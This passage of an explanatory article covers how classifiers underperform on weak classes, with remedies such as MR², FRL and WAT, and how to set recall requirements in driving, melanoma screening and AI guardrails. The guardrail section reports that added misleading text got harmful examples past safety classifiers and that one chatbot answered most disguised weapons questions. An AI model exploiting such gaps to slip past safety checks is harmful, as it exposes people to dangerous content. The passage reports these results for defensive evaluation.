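$$\gamma_y=\bar c\times\frac{a_y^{1/3}}{\text{average of }a_k^{1/3}\text{ over all classes}},\qquad a_k=\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert s_k\rVert^2$$

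Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$, $\lVert s_k\rVert^2$ is the average squared distance of its images from that vector, and $\bar c$ is the average margin setting, which the developer chooses. The cube root comes from a generalisation bound, a formula that limits a model's error on new images. With high probability,

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{training loss with margins}}{\ln 2}+\frac{C}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{a_k}{\gamma_k^2}}+\text{smaller terms}$$

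where $N$ is the number of training images and $C$ depends on the number of classes and the size of the final layer's weights. In plain words, a model should do well on new images if it fits its training images with room to spare, and classes with large or scattered features need more room. Larger margins shrink the second term but make the training loss harder to reduce. With the average margin fixed, the second term is smallest when each margin is proportional to the cube root of $a_k$. For two classes with $a_k$ of 1 and 8, that means one margin twice as large as the other, which makes the second term 13% smaller than equal margins would.

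On ImageNet the second term is almost certainly far above 100%, so the bound can't be used to predict a model's accuracy, only to guide how the margins are divided among classes. The formula also depends less on spread than the explanation implies. The paper reports that $\lVert s_k\rVert / \lVert\mu_k\rVert$ averages 0.33 on ImageNet. At that ratio, a class with twice the typical spread and a typical average vector gets a margin only about 9% larger.

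MR² also has a second loss term, which penalises two images of the same class if their features are too far apart. The limit is the same for every class, so the penalty falls mainly on scattered ones. These are the results, in percent, before and after adding both parts:

| Network | Test set | Overall | Easy third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100 | 70.9 → 73.9 | 84.5 → 85.9 | 56.7 → 61.9 |
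| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | ImageNet | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.5 → 89.9 | 52.6 → 55.9 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 75.2 → 76.9 | 91.1 → 91.5 | 56.4 → 59.6 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with MAE, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 80.4 → 82.0 | 94.5 → 94.8 | 62.7 → 66.1 |

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, class-specific margins alone raised accuracy on the hard third of classes to 60.4%, while using the same margin for every class left it at 56.5%. So the differences between the margins matter, even if the theory doesn't fully explain why. The gains also persisted with stronger data augmentation.

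Most of the gap remains, however. For the ViT-B/16, the difference between the easy and hard thirds only fell from 31.8 to 28.7 points. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch also had a weak baseline of 71.7%. Even the 74.2% it reached with MR² is well below the 77.8% that Cui and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50, so better ordinary training might have produced some of the gain. Zhu and colleagues also say that MR² doesn't address label noise or objects that appear together, so it isn't a remedy for a class like "screen".

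### Whether the easy classes lose nothing

Zhu and colleagues say that MR² improves hard classes without trading off easy ones. Their average results support this well, since the easy third gained 0.3 to 1.4 points with every network they tried on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gains for individual networks are less certain. For the fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50, the easy gain of 0.4 points is about the same as the baseline's standard deviation between runs. With three runs each with and without MR², the results could also be consistent with a small loss.

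A rise in the average accuracy of easy classes doesn't show that no easy class got worse. The easy third of ImageNet contains about 333 classes. If 100 of them lost 3 points each and the rest gained 1.9 each, the average would still rise by 0.4 points.

The paper doesn't say which model's results define "easy". If the researchers ranked the classes separately for each model, a class that dropped out of the top third under MR² would no longer count towards the easy average. If they used the baseline's test results for both models, the selection effect described earlier would make the gain on hard classes look larger than it is.

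The only class-by-class results for MR² are on CIFAR-10, with a model trained on a tenth of the usual data. All ten classes improved, with "cat" rising from 62.5% to 71.6% and "bird" from 70.1% to 78.3%. "Automobile" rose only from 91.4% to 92.1%, which is within sampling error for 1,000 test images. These results are encouraging but may not carry over to larger datasets, because a model short of data gains more from any good regularisation, and gains in one class are less likely to come at the expense of another when there are ten classes instead of 1,000. A developer who uses MR² on a large set of classes should therefore run the paired comparison from the previous section on each easy class that matters.

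### Collecting more data

Collecting new training images is the most expensive remedy, but it is often the best one when a class is rare or the existing images don't cover its full variety. Before paying for new images, developers should check that the class's errors don't come from faulty labels or from the kind of overlap with another class's training images that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

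Adding images to a weak class also has diminishing returns. The second term in the bound above is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many images. Real networks don't follow the bound exactly, but a developer can measure the trend by training on a quarter, half and all of the weak class's images and checking whether recall is still rising.

In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used only generated images, which are cheaper, to train small networks to imitate robust teachers. When each class had the same number of images, the small networks were weak on the same classes as their teachers, and the gaps between classes were wider. FERD generates more images of the classes on which the teacher is easiest to attack. On CIFAR-10, its worst-class accuracy under a strong attack was 6.4 points higher than that of the best earlier method. But FERD also changes the generated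 images and the attacks used in training, so the extra images may account for only part of that gain.

### Fair Robust Learning

Robustness needs separate remedies because a class's robust error has two parts. One is clean error, and the other is the share of images that an attack flips from right to wrong, which Xu and colleagues call boundary error. Their method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), minimises average error subject to limits for every class $i$:

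$$\text{clean error}_i-\text{average clean error}\le\tau_1,\qquad \text{boundary error}_i-\text{average boundary error}\le\tau_2$$

FRL starts from an adversarially trained network and holds out 300 training images per class. It periodically measures both errors on these images, raises the weight of any class that exceeds a limit, and continues training.

Reweighting worked for clean error but not for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues weighted the boundary error of "deer" up to 4.5 times as heavily as that of other classes, its boundary error fell but its clean error rose. FRL can therefore also train a vulnerable class against larger perturbations, up to 16/255. For "deer", this lowered boundary error without raising clean error.

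With both techniques and limits of 5 points, worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.5%, compared with 17.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Average robust accuracy was also higher (47.3%, up from 43.6%), while average clean accuracy was slightly lower (83.0%, down from 84.5%). TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its output, had a higher average robust accuracy of 50.7% at its stronger setting, but a lower worst-class robust accuracy of 22.4%.

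The limits are targets that the trained model may not meet. Both were set at 5 points, but on the test set the worst class's clean error was 9.8 points above average and the worst boundary error was 8.8 points above average.

Other methods use the same two controls. Class-wise calibrated training (CFA) adjusts the perturbation size and other training settings for each class during training. Distance-aware training (DAFA) sets weights and perturbation sizes according to how similar the classes are, so that when a hard class improves, the losses fall mainly on the classes it resembles. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to unbalanced data, with larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes.

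Confusional spectral regularisation, which Jin and colleagues published in 2025, penalises a measure of how large and concentrated the errors are in the confusion matrix under attack. Zhu and colleagues tried a version of it on clean ImageNet images. It raised recall by 0.2 points on the hardest third of classes and lowered it by 0.3 on the easiest third, so a method designed for robustness to attacks may not improve recall on clean images.

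### Training for the worst class under attack

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, aim directly at the class with the highest robust loss. After each pass through the training data, their method measures the loss $L_k$ of every class under attack on held-out images, and sets the class's weight for the next pass to

$$w_k\propto\exp\big(\eta\times\text{sum of }L_k\text{ over all passes so far}\big)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, a class whose loss has been 0.5 higher than another's for 20 passes gets $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times the other's weight. The sum of losses changes slowly, so sudden jumps from one class to another are less likely. The average loss over all classes also gets a weight, as if it were an extra class, so training never completely ignores any class.

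A theorem for the method limits the worst class's loss, but the limit applies to each class at its own best point in training. One class might do best after 60 passes through the data and another after 90, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any single saved model is good on all of them.

In a chart in the paper, TRADES has an average robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on its worst class. The main comparison, shown in the table, seems to use a different run, since TRADES has a higher average there even under a longer attack. All five models are ResNet-18s with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the least accuracy that the nine classes other than TRADES's weakest could have lost on average.

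| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class | Robust accuracy lost by the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1% | 64.6% | 48.6% | 21.7% | – |
| FRL, reweighting | 81.8% | 69.2% | 46.1% | 25.4% | 3.3 points |
| FRL, reweighting and larger perturbations | 80.7% | 71.4% | 45.9% | 26.1% | 3.5 points |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 76.3% | 67.1% | 40.3% | 29.2% | 10.1 points |
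| WAT | 81.0% | 69.5% | 46.0% | 30.1% | 3.8 points |

WAT raised robust accuracy on the worst class by 8.4 points but lowered average robust accuracy by 2.6 points and average clean accuracy by 1.1. With 1,000 test images per class, the model correctly classified at least 84 more attacked images from the worst class, but at least 344 fewer from the other classes combined.

The setting $\eta$ controls this trade-off. At 0.05, WAT gained 6.4 points on the worst class and lost 1.6 on average. At 0.5, it gained 9.4 and lost 4.7, so the extra 3 points on the worst class lowered the average by another 3.1. Too much weight can also hurt the weak class. When Li and Liu set the weakest class's weight by hand, raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 helped that class while barely lowering the average, but raising it to 0.25 lowered both.

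*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* uses a similar method called CFOL, which draws half of the training images equally from all classes and the other half mostly from classes with high loss. Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy rose from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. Ordinary adversarial training also benefited from saving the model when its worst class did best on held-out images, but it didn't consistently match CFOL.

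Over three runs with the same settings, however, CFOL's worst-class robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, while its average varied by 0.1. If other methods vary as much, most of the differences between the four remedies in the table could be due to chance. WAT's lead of 0.9 points over cost-sensitive learning is within the sampling error of the test images alone. Its lead of almost 6 points in average accuracy is much less likely to be due to chance.

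Li and Liu also propose a single score for remedies, the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. This score can mislead when worst-class accuracy starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, one version of FRL raised worst-class accuracy under one attack from 1% to 2%, or one more correct image out of 100, and scored 0.90. WAT's gain on CIFAR-10 was much more useful but scored 0.33.

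### The objection that equality can come from making good classes worse

A developer can always close a gap between classes by lowering performance on the best ones. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling down in computer vision* that existing fairness methods did roughly this to image classifiers. The methods lowered performance for every group, most of all for the best-performing ones, and many harmed even the most disadvantaged groups. The researchers argue that most fairness methods were designed for simple models and don't suit large networks. Of the methods they tested, only their own, which adapts data augmentation, improved results for the disadvantaged groups. They studied groups rather than labelled classes, but methods for closing class gaps are similar and carry a similar danger.

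Cost-sensitive learning in the table above is a partial example of levelling down. In the same experiments, under a different attack, its class accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 12 for WAT and 16 for TRADES. A team that judged the models by evenness would choose it, even though WAT was better on average and on the worst class. The example is only partial because cost-sensitive learning did improve the worst class considerably.

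Developers can partly answer the objection by aiming for higher recall on the weak class instead of a smaller gap. Damage to other classes then never counts as progress, and developers can ask whether a different remedy would achieve the same gain with less damage.

Helping weak classes doesn't always lower average accuracy. On STL10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 5.9% to 12.3% and average robust accuracy from 36.9% to 37.6%, although average clean accuracy fell by 2 points. On house numbers, FRL improved both average and worst-class accuracy on clean and attacked images. MR² raised average accuracy for both easy and hard classes. These results don't prove that every class improved.

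Sometimes a loss of accuracy on one class is also worth accepting. If a car's classifier recognises 98% of trees and 40% of cyclists, losing two percentage points on trees to gain ten on cyclists is probably a good trade. Losing those two points on pedestrians would be much harder to justify. Zietlow and colleagues' finding counts most against methods that make performance worse for everyone, because no view about which classes matter most can justify that.

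Training a better model often helps weak classes, but not always. In Li and Liu's experiments, switching from a ResNet-18 to a much larger network raised the average robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 51.2%, but lowered its worst-class robust accuracy from 21.7% to 20.9%. On the larger network, WAT reached 30.7% on its worst class, with an average of 49.1%.

### When to accept a remedy

A developer should accept a remedy only if the weak class improves on fresh data and no critical class falls below its requirement.

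Fresh data means images that played no part in finding the weak class, choosing the remedy or tuning it. Developers should test both the old and new models on these images. If they test only the new model on them, a remedy that does nothing can appear to help. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good classes, the lowest-scoring class would appear to gain about 20 points.

For critical classes, the lower end of the confidence interval for recall should meet the requirement, not just the observed recall. Suppose a change meant to improve cyclist recall lowers pedestrian recall from 90% to 87% on 800 new images, and the requirement is 85%. The 95% interval runs from 84.5% to 89.2%. Its lower end is below the requirement, so the developer needs more pedestrian images before accepting the change. Precision can have a requirement too, since a threshold change that improves cyclist recall may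 also make the car brake for things that aren't there.

If the remedy is meant to improve robustness, the final test should use a stronger attack than the one used in training. CFOL's worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.0% under PGD but only 20.7% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden a failure to meet a 30% requirement. The 20.7% was still better than the 12.6% from ordinary adversarial training. If every remedy fails, a developer can still restrict how the system uses the class or let the model abstain when its confidence is low.

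## Weak classes as safety risks, and how to set requirements for them

A weak class becomes dangerous when mistakes on it cause serious harm, the system meets the class often enough for them to matter, and nothing later in the system catches them. A flower-recognition app, for example, can get one kind of flower wrong every time without hurting anyone. An adversary adds to the danger by seeking out the weak class, which can turn a rare input into a common one.

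Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 language models, with 110 questions in each of ten categories. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of all the questions, but to 75.5% of those that presented chemical or biological weapons as a medical matter. That category accounts for about 83 of the model's 96 unsafe answers. Grok-4.3 is a chatbot rather than a classifier, but its overall rate hides the weak category in the same way that overall accuracy hides a weak class. An adversary who wanted the information could exploit this weakness by asking mainly such questions, which ordinary users would hardly ever ask.

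Public accident reports rarely include class recalls, so it is hard to say whether a weak class has ever caused a real accident. In one well-documented crash that involved a mislabelled pedestrian, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict her path. The Board also found that the designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The crash doesn't show that the software had low recall on pedestrians in general.

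### From a hazard to a minimum recall

A developer can work from a hazard to a requirement in six steps:

1. Name the harmful confusion, including the true class, the wrong label and what the system would then do.
2. Estimate exposure, meaning how often the system will meet the class in a situation where the label matters.
3. Estimate how often a confusion would get past the later safeguards and cause harm, and how serious the harm would be.
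4. Decide how much harm is tolerable, and work out the highest acceptable rate of the confusion.
5. Test the system against that rate on new data, at the settings it will have in use.
6. Release the system, restrict its use, add a fallback, or hold it back.

The fourth step needs only a short formula. Let $E$ be the number of relevant encounters per year, $q$ the share of them in which the confusion occurs, and $u$ the share of confusions that end in harm. The expected number of harmful events per year is $E\times q\times u$. If the developer will tolerate at most $T$ per year, then

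$$q\le\frac{T}{E\,u}$$

For the cyclists in the invented road test, suppose a fleet of cars has 100,000 encounters a year with a cyclist in its path. When the classifier calls the cyclist a car, a separate radar brake prevents a collision in all but one in 1,000 cases. The developer tolerates one collision in ten years, so $T=0.1$. The highest acceptable confusion rate is then 0.1 / (100,000 × 0.001), or 0.1%. The road model calls 30 of 200 cyclists cars, a rate of 15%, which would cause about 15 collisions a year.

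If the car brakes the same way for cyclists and pedestrians, mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian is harmless. The requirement is therefore that the model labels at least 99.9% of cyclists as either cyclists or pedestrians. By the earlier formula for error-free tests, 2,995 independent cyclist examples without a miss would support the claim that the model meets this requirement.

The estimate of $u$ deserves the most suspicion because the same conditions may cause both safeguards to fail, so the developer has to measure it on cases where the classifier fails. If heavy rain causes many of the classifier's errors and also weakens the radar, the brake might miss one in 20 of those cases instead of one in 1,000, and the expected number of collisions would be 50 times higher.

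A minimum recall requirement also needs a limit on false alarms at the same settings. Otherwise a model could pass by labelling everything a cyclist, which would keep the car from moving.

If the model fails, the developer may still be able to reduce exposure. Suppose the fleet kept to motorways and met only 100 cyclists a year. Even at the present 15% confusion rate, it would cause about one collision in 67 years, which is within the limit. This works only if the cars stay on such roads and the exposure estimate is right. Temporary conditions can make this approach fail, as the motorway data below show.

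### Weighting by harm and equal protection

The formula allows a higher rate of confusion for rarer classes. Suppose the fleet meets wheelchair users a hundredth as often as cyclists, and the developer applies the same limit of one collision in ten years. The acceptable rate of confusion rises from 0.1% to 10%. The total number of collisions is no higher than for cyclists, but each wheelchair user in the car's path faces 100 times the risk that a cyclist does.

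A second limit, on the risk per encounter, prevents this. If the developer caps the chance of a collision at one in a million per encounter and the radar brake fails one time in 1,000, the confusion rate can't exceed 0.1% for either group, however small that group is. The cap also rules out the motorway plan above, because a cyclist who got in the way would face a risk of about one in 6,700.

One could go further and require the same recall for every class. Nobody would then have to estimate harm, which is an advantage because such estimates are uncertain and the company that makes them may suffer little when they are wrong. But the rule gives a missed tree branch the same weight as a missed child, and a developer can satisfy it by lowering recall on the better classes.

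Weighting by harm doesn't have those faults, and it also gives a decision threshold. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, a system with reliable confidences does least harm by raising the alarm whenever

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

where $p$ is its confidence that the dangerous class is present. If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The usual threshold of 50% is therefore not a neutral choice, since it assumes that both mistakes cost the same.

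The two principles are compatible if they apply to different comparisons. Harm can determine how much stricter the standard should be for people than for traffic cones. People who would suffer the same injury should all face the same low risk per encounter.

### Driving: pedestrians in motorway roadworks

Roadworks bring people onto motorways, which are supposed to be free of pedestrians. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded a German motorway construction zone with cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They tracked 53 pedestrians and two cyclists in 19.3 km of daytime driving, so a developer who had assumed zero exposure to pedestrians on motorways would have been wrong on this road.

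They then trained three detectors, which have to locate each object in three dimensions as well as label it. The table gives average precision for the daytime test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Class | PETR (cameras only) | CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Motorcycle or bicycle | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Trailer | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
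| Barrier | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Bus | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Pedestrian | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The camera detector's score of 0.12 for pedestrians is its average precision, which depends on both precision and recall, so it doesn't mean that the detector found 12% of them. To calculate average precision, the tester sorts the detector's predictions of a class by confidence and works down the list, noting precision and recall at each point. Average precision is roughly the area under the resulting curve. A detector that found 12 of 100 pedestrians with no false alarms would score about 0.12, though it would miss most people. A detector would also score about 0.12 if it found 60 of them but only one in five of its predictions was right, which would make the car brake repeatedly for no reason.

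The benchmark also takes position into account, counting a prediction as correct if its centre is close enough to that of a real object. It averages the results over several distance limits, the strictest of which is half a metre. PETR placed the objects it found an average of 0.87 m from their true positions. A car might well brake in time for a pedestrian who is that far from the predicted spot, even though the prediction counts as a miss under the strictest limit. So although the score of 0.12 is a strong warning about the camera detector, a safety requirement has to use recall at the confidence threshold the car will use, with a position error the car can tolerate.

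A requirement should also count the right pedestrians. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) criticize average precision for ignoring an object's type and speed, and whether missing it could lead to a collision. A person stepping into the road counts the same as one walking away behind the car. They propose treating a pedestrian as critical if the area the person could reach overlaps with the area the car could reach, or if the person is on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. In simulated traffic, 96% of the pedestrians this rule selected were critical according to the reference labels, but it found only 45% of the critical ones. A developer who tested recall only on the selected pedestrians would therefore leave out more than half of the critical ones.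 "Critical" also has no standard definition, so a requirement has to state its own.

The *WorkIng* results are too uncertain to set a minimum recall from. The test set contains a tenth of the recordings, so if the pedestrians were spread evenly, the pedestrian scores come from about five people seen in many frames. The gap between PETR and CenterPoint is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 0.71 and 0.64 may be due to chance. Xie and colleagues merged cyclists with motorcyclists, so cyclists have no separate score, though one based on the two cyclists in the data would have meant little.

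The night data contained only two pedestrians, and the night test left out pedestrians, buses and two-wheelers. On the four classes tested in both conditions, CenterPoint's average score fell from 0.89 by day to 0.78 at night, mostly because its score on trailers fell from 0.87 to 0.44. PETR's average on the same classes fell from 0.46 to 0.33. CenterPoint's overall score was still slightly higher at night (0.78) than by day (0.76), because, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, the missing classes inflate the night averages. For a car that drives at night, an untested class should count as failing its requirement until someone tests it.

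LiDAR could serve as the later safeguard for a camera system that is weak on pedestrians, but the developer would have to show that the LiDAR detector finds the pedestrians the cameras miss. Distant or half-hidden people may be hard for both sensors to detect.

### Medicine: missed melanomas

Li, Bedros and colleagues (2026), in *MDSkin-Net*, trained a network to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in magnified photographs of skin. On the 600 test images of a public benchmark, its sensitivity (recall on melanomas) was 52.1% and its specificity (recall on everything else) 94.8%. Melanomas make up 19.5% of the test images, so overall accuracy is

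0.195 × 52.1% + 0.805 × 94.8% = 86.5%

At that accuracy, the network missed nearly half of the melanomas. In whole images, it found 61 of 117 melanomas and raised 25 false alarms. Of the 514 lesions it classified as not melanoma, 56, or about one in nine, were melanomas. A program that never predicted melanoma would have an accuracy of 80.5%.

These figures apply at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Li and colleagues report that at a lower threshold the network can reach a recall of about 0.7 with a precision of about 0.55. The second column below follows from those rounded values.

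| | Threshold of 0.5 | Recall of about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 61 | 82 |
| Melanomas missed | 56 | 35 |
| False alarms | 25 | 67 |
| Overall accuracy | 86.5% | 83.0% |

With the lower threshold, the classifier finds 21 more melanomas but raises 42 more false alarms. The lower threshold does less harm if missing a melanoma is more than twice as bad as sending a healthy patient for another examination, and few doctors would dispute that it is. But it also lowers overall accuracy by 3.5 points, so a team that chose the threshold by accuracy would choose the higher, more dangerous one.

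The AUC doesn't help with this choice because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. In the 2017 competition that used the same test images, the top two entries had melanoma AUCs of 86.8% and 85.6%. At their submitted thresholds, the first found 73.5% of the melanomas and the second found 10.3%. Their specificities were 85.1% and 99.8%, which gives accuracies of 82.8% and 82.3%. A clinic comparing the two systems by AUC or accuracy would not have learned that the second missed about nine in ten melanomas.

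Li and colleagues present the network as a triage tool whose results an expert reviews, not as a replacement for diagnosis. Whether that makes the weak class safe depends on which results the expert reviews. A dermatologist who looks at every image can still catch the network's misses, although a reassuring label may make the dermatologist less careful. If the network saves time because nobody looks closely at the lesions it clears, the review can't catch the 56 missed melanomas. Li and colleagues expect the high specificity to reduce the dermatologist's work on clearly negative cases, which suggests that at least some cleared lesions would not get a close look.

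A requirement for this use might be that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 95% at a stated specificity. With 117 melanomas, the present interval runs from 43% to 61%, so chance can't plausibly explain the shortfall. The requirement also needs trustworthy labels. Li and colleagues caution that their results show agreement with expert opinion, because doctors assigned the labels from appearance rather than tissue samples.

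For rare diseases, even measuring recall is difficult. In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,354 difficult skin cases from medical journals and tested 22 models that accept images and text. The best, Google's MedGemma-27B, gave the right diagnosis in 26.1% of cases. MedGemma had reached 71.8% on an earlier test with 79 kinds of skin condition, but the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone. The new cases cover 2,101 conditions, or about three cases each, which is too few to set and test a minimum recall for every disease. A developer can instead set a minimum for a superclass of diseases that call for the same action, such as "needs urgent referral".

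### Guardrail classifiers: uneven protection across categories

A guardrail classifier labels the prompts or outputs of another AI system as safe or harmful. Its weak classes are kinds of harmful content. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples, which language models generated from the policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. Every unsafe example had a similar but harmless counterpart.

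On Instagram's policies, the guardrails had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. F1 doesn't directly measure how much harmful content gets through. If precision were 70% in both categories, which is close to the benchmark's average for social media, recall would be about 73% for hate speech and 17% for identity misrepresentation. Over all the social media examples, average recall was 47.9%, so on average the guardrails let through more than half of the unsafe content, while raising comparatively few false alarms.

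Newer guardrails are not better in every category. On the Instagram policies, the average F1 score of Meta's LlamaGuard rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its hate speech score fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. The changes are much larger in some other domains, as the recalls in this table show.

| Source of the policies | LlamaGuard 1 | LlamaGuard 2 | LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | LlamaGuard 4 |
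|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging and posting platforms | 22.9% | 36.3% | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Online communities | 27.6% | 49.0% | 52.2% | 60.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.7% | 86.2% | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| EU AI Act | 10.8% | 53.4% | 38.7% | 3.8% |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 9.8% | 60.2% | 24.5% | 3.4% |

A company that relied on version 2 to catch requests that break European rules would have lost nearly all of that protection by upgrading. This may be because each version follows its own list of hazards, and later lists fit these rules less well. Whatever the cause, companies need to test a guardrail on the policy it will enforce.

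da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, point out that guardrails divide harmful content into different categories, which makes them hard to compare. Of the existing guardrails they tried on their own seven categories, LlamaGuard 3 (8B) did best, with an average F1 score of 0.517. A score of this kind requires the guardrail to name the right category, but if the system blocks a fraud request that the guardrail has labelled "harmful advice", the mistake does no harm. The harmful confusion is between unsafe and safe, so a requirement should count a request as caught if the guardrail flags it under any category that leads to the same action.

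da Cruz Filho and colleagues also used this model's labels to train smaller guardrails, and a weak category can spread in this way. A small guardrail that imitates its teacher perfectly will miss the same requests.

At least one recent guardrail, LR-Guard, shows no wide gaps between categories. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports strong F1 scores for it in all 14 categories of harmful content in the WildGuardMix dataset. LR-Guard matched an earlier guardrail in nine categories, beat it in three and did slightly worse in two. However, this version of LR-Guard was trained on the dataset's training examples, so the result doesn't show how it would do on an unfamiliar policy.

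The definition of accuracy can also hide a gap. *SafeLens* (2026), a paper on video guardrails, points out that an earlier benchmark counted harmless videos within its unsafe categories. If half the videos in a category are harmless, a guardrail that never flags anything has 50% accuracy but zero recall. *SafeLens* avoids this by putting safe videos in a separate class.

The total number of misses sometimes limits how low recall can be in the worst category. In the medical study, LlamaGuard 3 (1B) blocked 1,085 of the 1,100 dangerous questions. Even if all 15 misses fell in one category of 110 questions, recall there would be 86%. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 506, and its 594 misses are enough for as many as five of the ten categories to have had zero recall.

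*ExpGuard* (2026) reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is a useful form for a guardrail requirement. Its guardrail for specialised subjects caught 86.2% of harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many harmless prompts the guardrail receives. Among a million prompts of which 1,000 were harmful, it would catch 862 and wrongly flag 9,990. A developer could set a low false-alarm limit for the whole system and a minimum recall for each serious category, then adjust each category's threshold to meet both, if possible.

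An attacker can search for the category the guardrail handles worst, so the minimum for a category shouldn't be relaxed just because ordinary users rarely make such requests. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading guardrails all flagged and added text designed to mislead the guardrails. The attacks got past WildGuard 20% of the time on average and past Granite Guardian (5B) 93% of the time. In the EU AI Act examples, attacks succeeded less often in the categories covering practices that the Act bans outright. That is reassuring about the most serious categories, but a system with high requirements for them still needs to be tested against attacks.

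### Whether abstaining makes a weak class safe

A common fallback is to let the model abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person or a cautious default. This works well on average because confident predictions are usually more accurate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether abstaining also works for the groups on which a model is least accurate.

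Their groups combine a label with another feature. In chest X-rays, one group was patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube or other device. The researchers gradually raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the cases where the model still made a prediction. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 77% to 95% on the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% on the worst. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell. On the other three datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and according to Stanford AI Lab it never gained more than 10 points until the model was making predictions on very few cases.

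The explanation lies in confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues define the margin as the model's confidence when it is right, and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$, the model answers correctly when the margin is at least $\tau$, answers wrongly when it is at most $-\tau$, and abstains in between. For a group whose margins $m$ follow a distribution with cumulative function $F$, accuracy on the answered cases is

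$$\frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

They proved that if the distribution is symmetric and has a regular shape, like a bell curve, raising the threshold increases this accuracy when the model starts above 50% on the group and decreases it when the model starts below 50%. So a model that is usually wrong about a group tends to be wrong most often when it is most confident.

In the road test, for example, suppose that each class's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred so that the recalls are 98%, 90% and 40%. Suppose also that the model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

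| Class | Wrong before abstaining | Still wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2% | 0.1% | 14% | 99.9% |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 1.1% | 38% | 98.2% |
| Cyclist | 60% | 23% | 67% | 32% |

Raising the threshold lowers accuracy on the cyclists that the model still labels from 40% to 32%, but it also lowers the share of all cyclists that the model mislabels from 60% to 23%. A higher threshold can never add a wrong answer, because it only removes answers. If the fallback is safe, the share of all cyclists mislabeled is the relevant figure, and abstaining has helped.

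The fallback helps the weak class much less, though. It removes 89% of the errors on pedestrians but only 62% of those on cyclists, whose remaining error rate of 23% is far above the 0.1% requirement set earlier. It also abstains on two thirds of all cyclists. If abstaining means braking, the car will brake very often, and if it means asking a person, that person needs time to answer. People may also trust any answer the system does give, which would be a mistake for cyclists.

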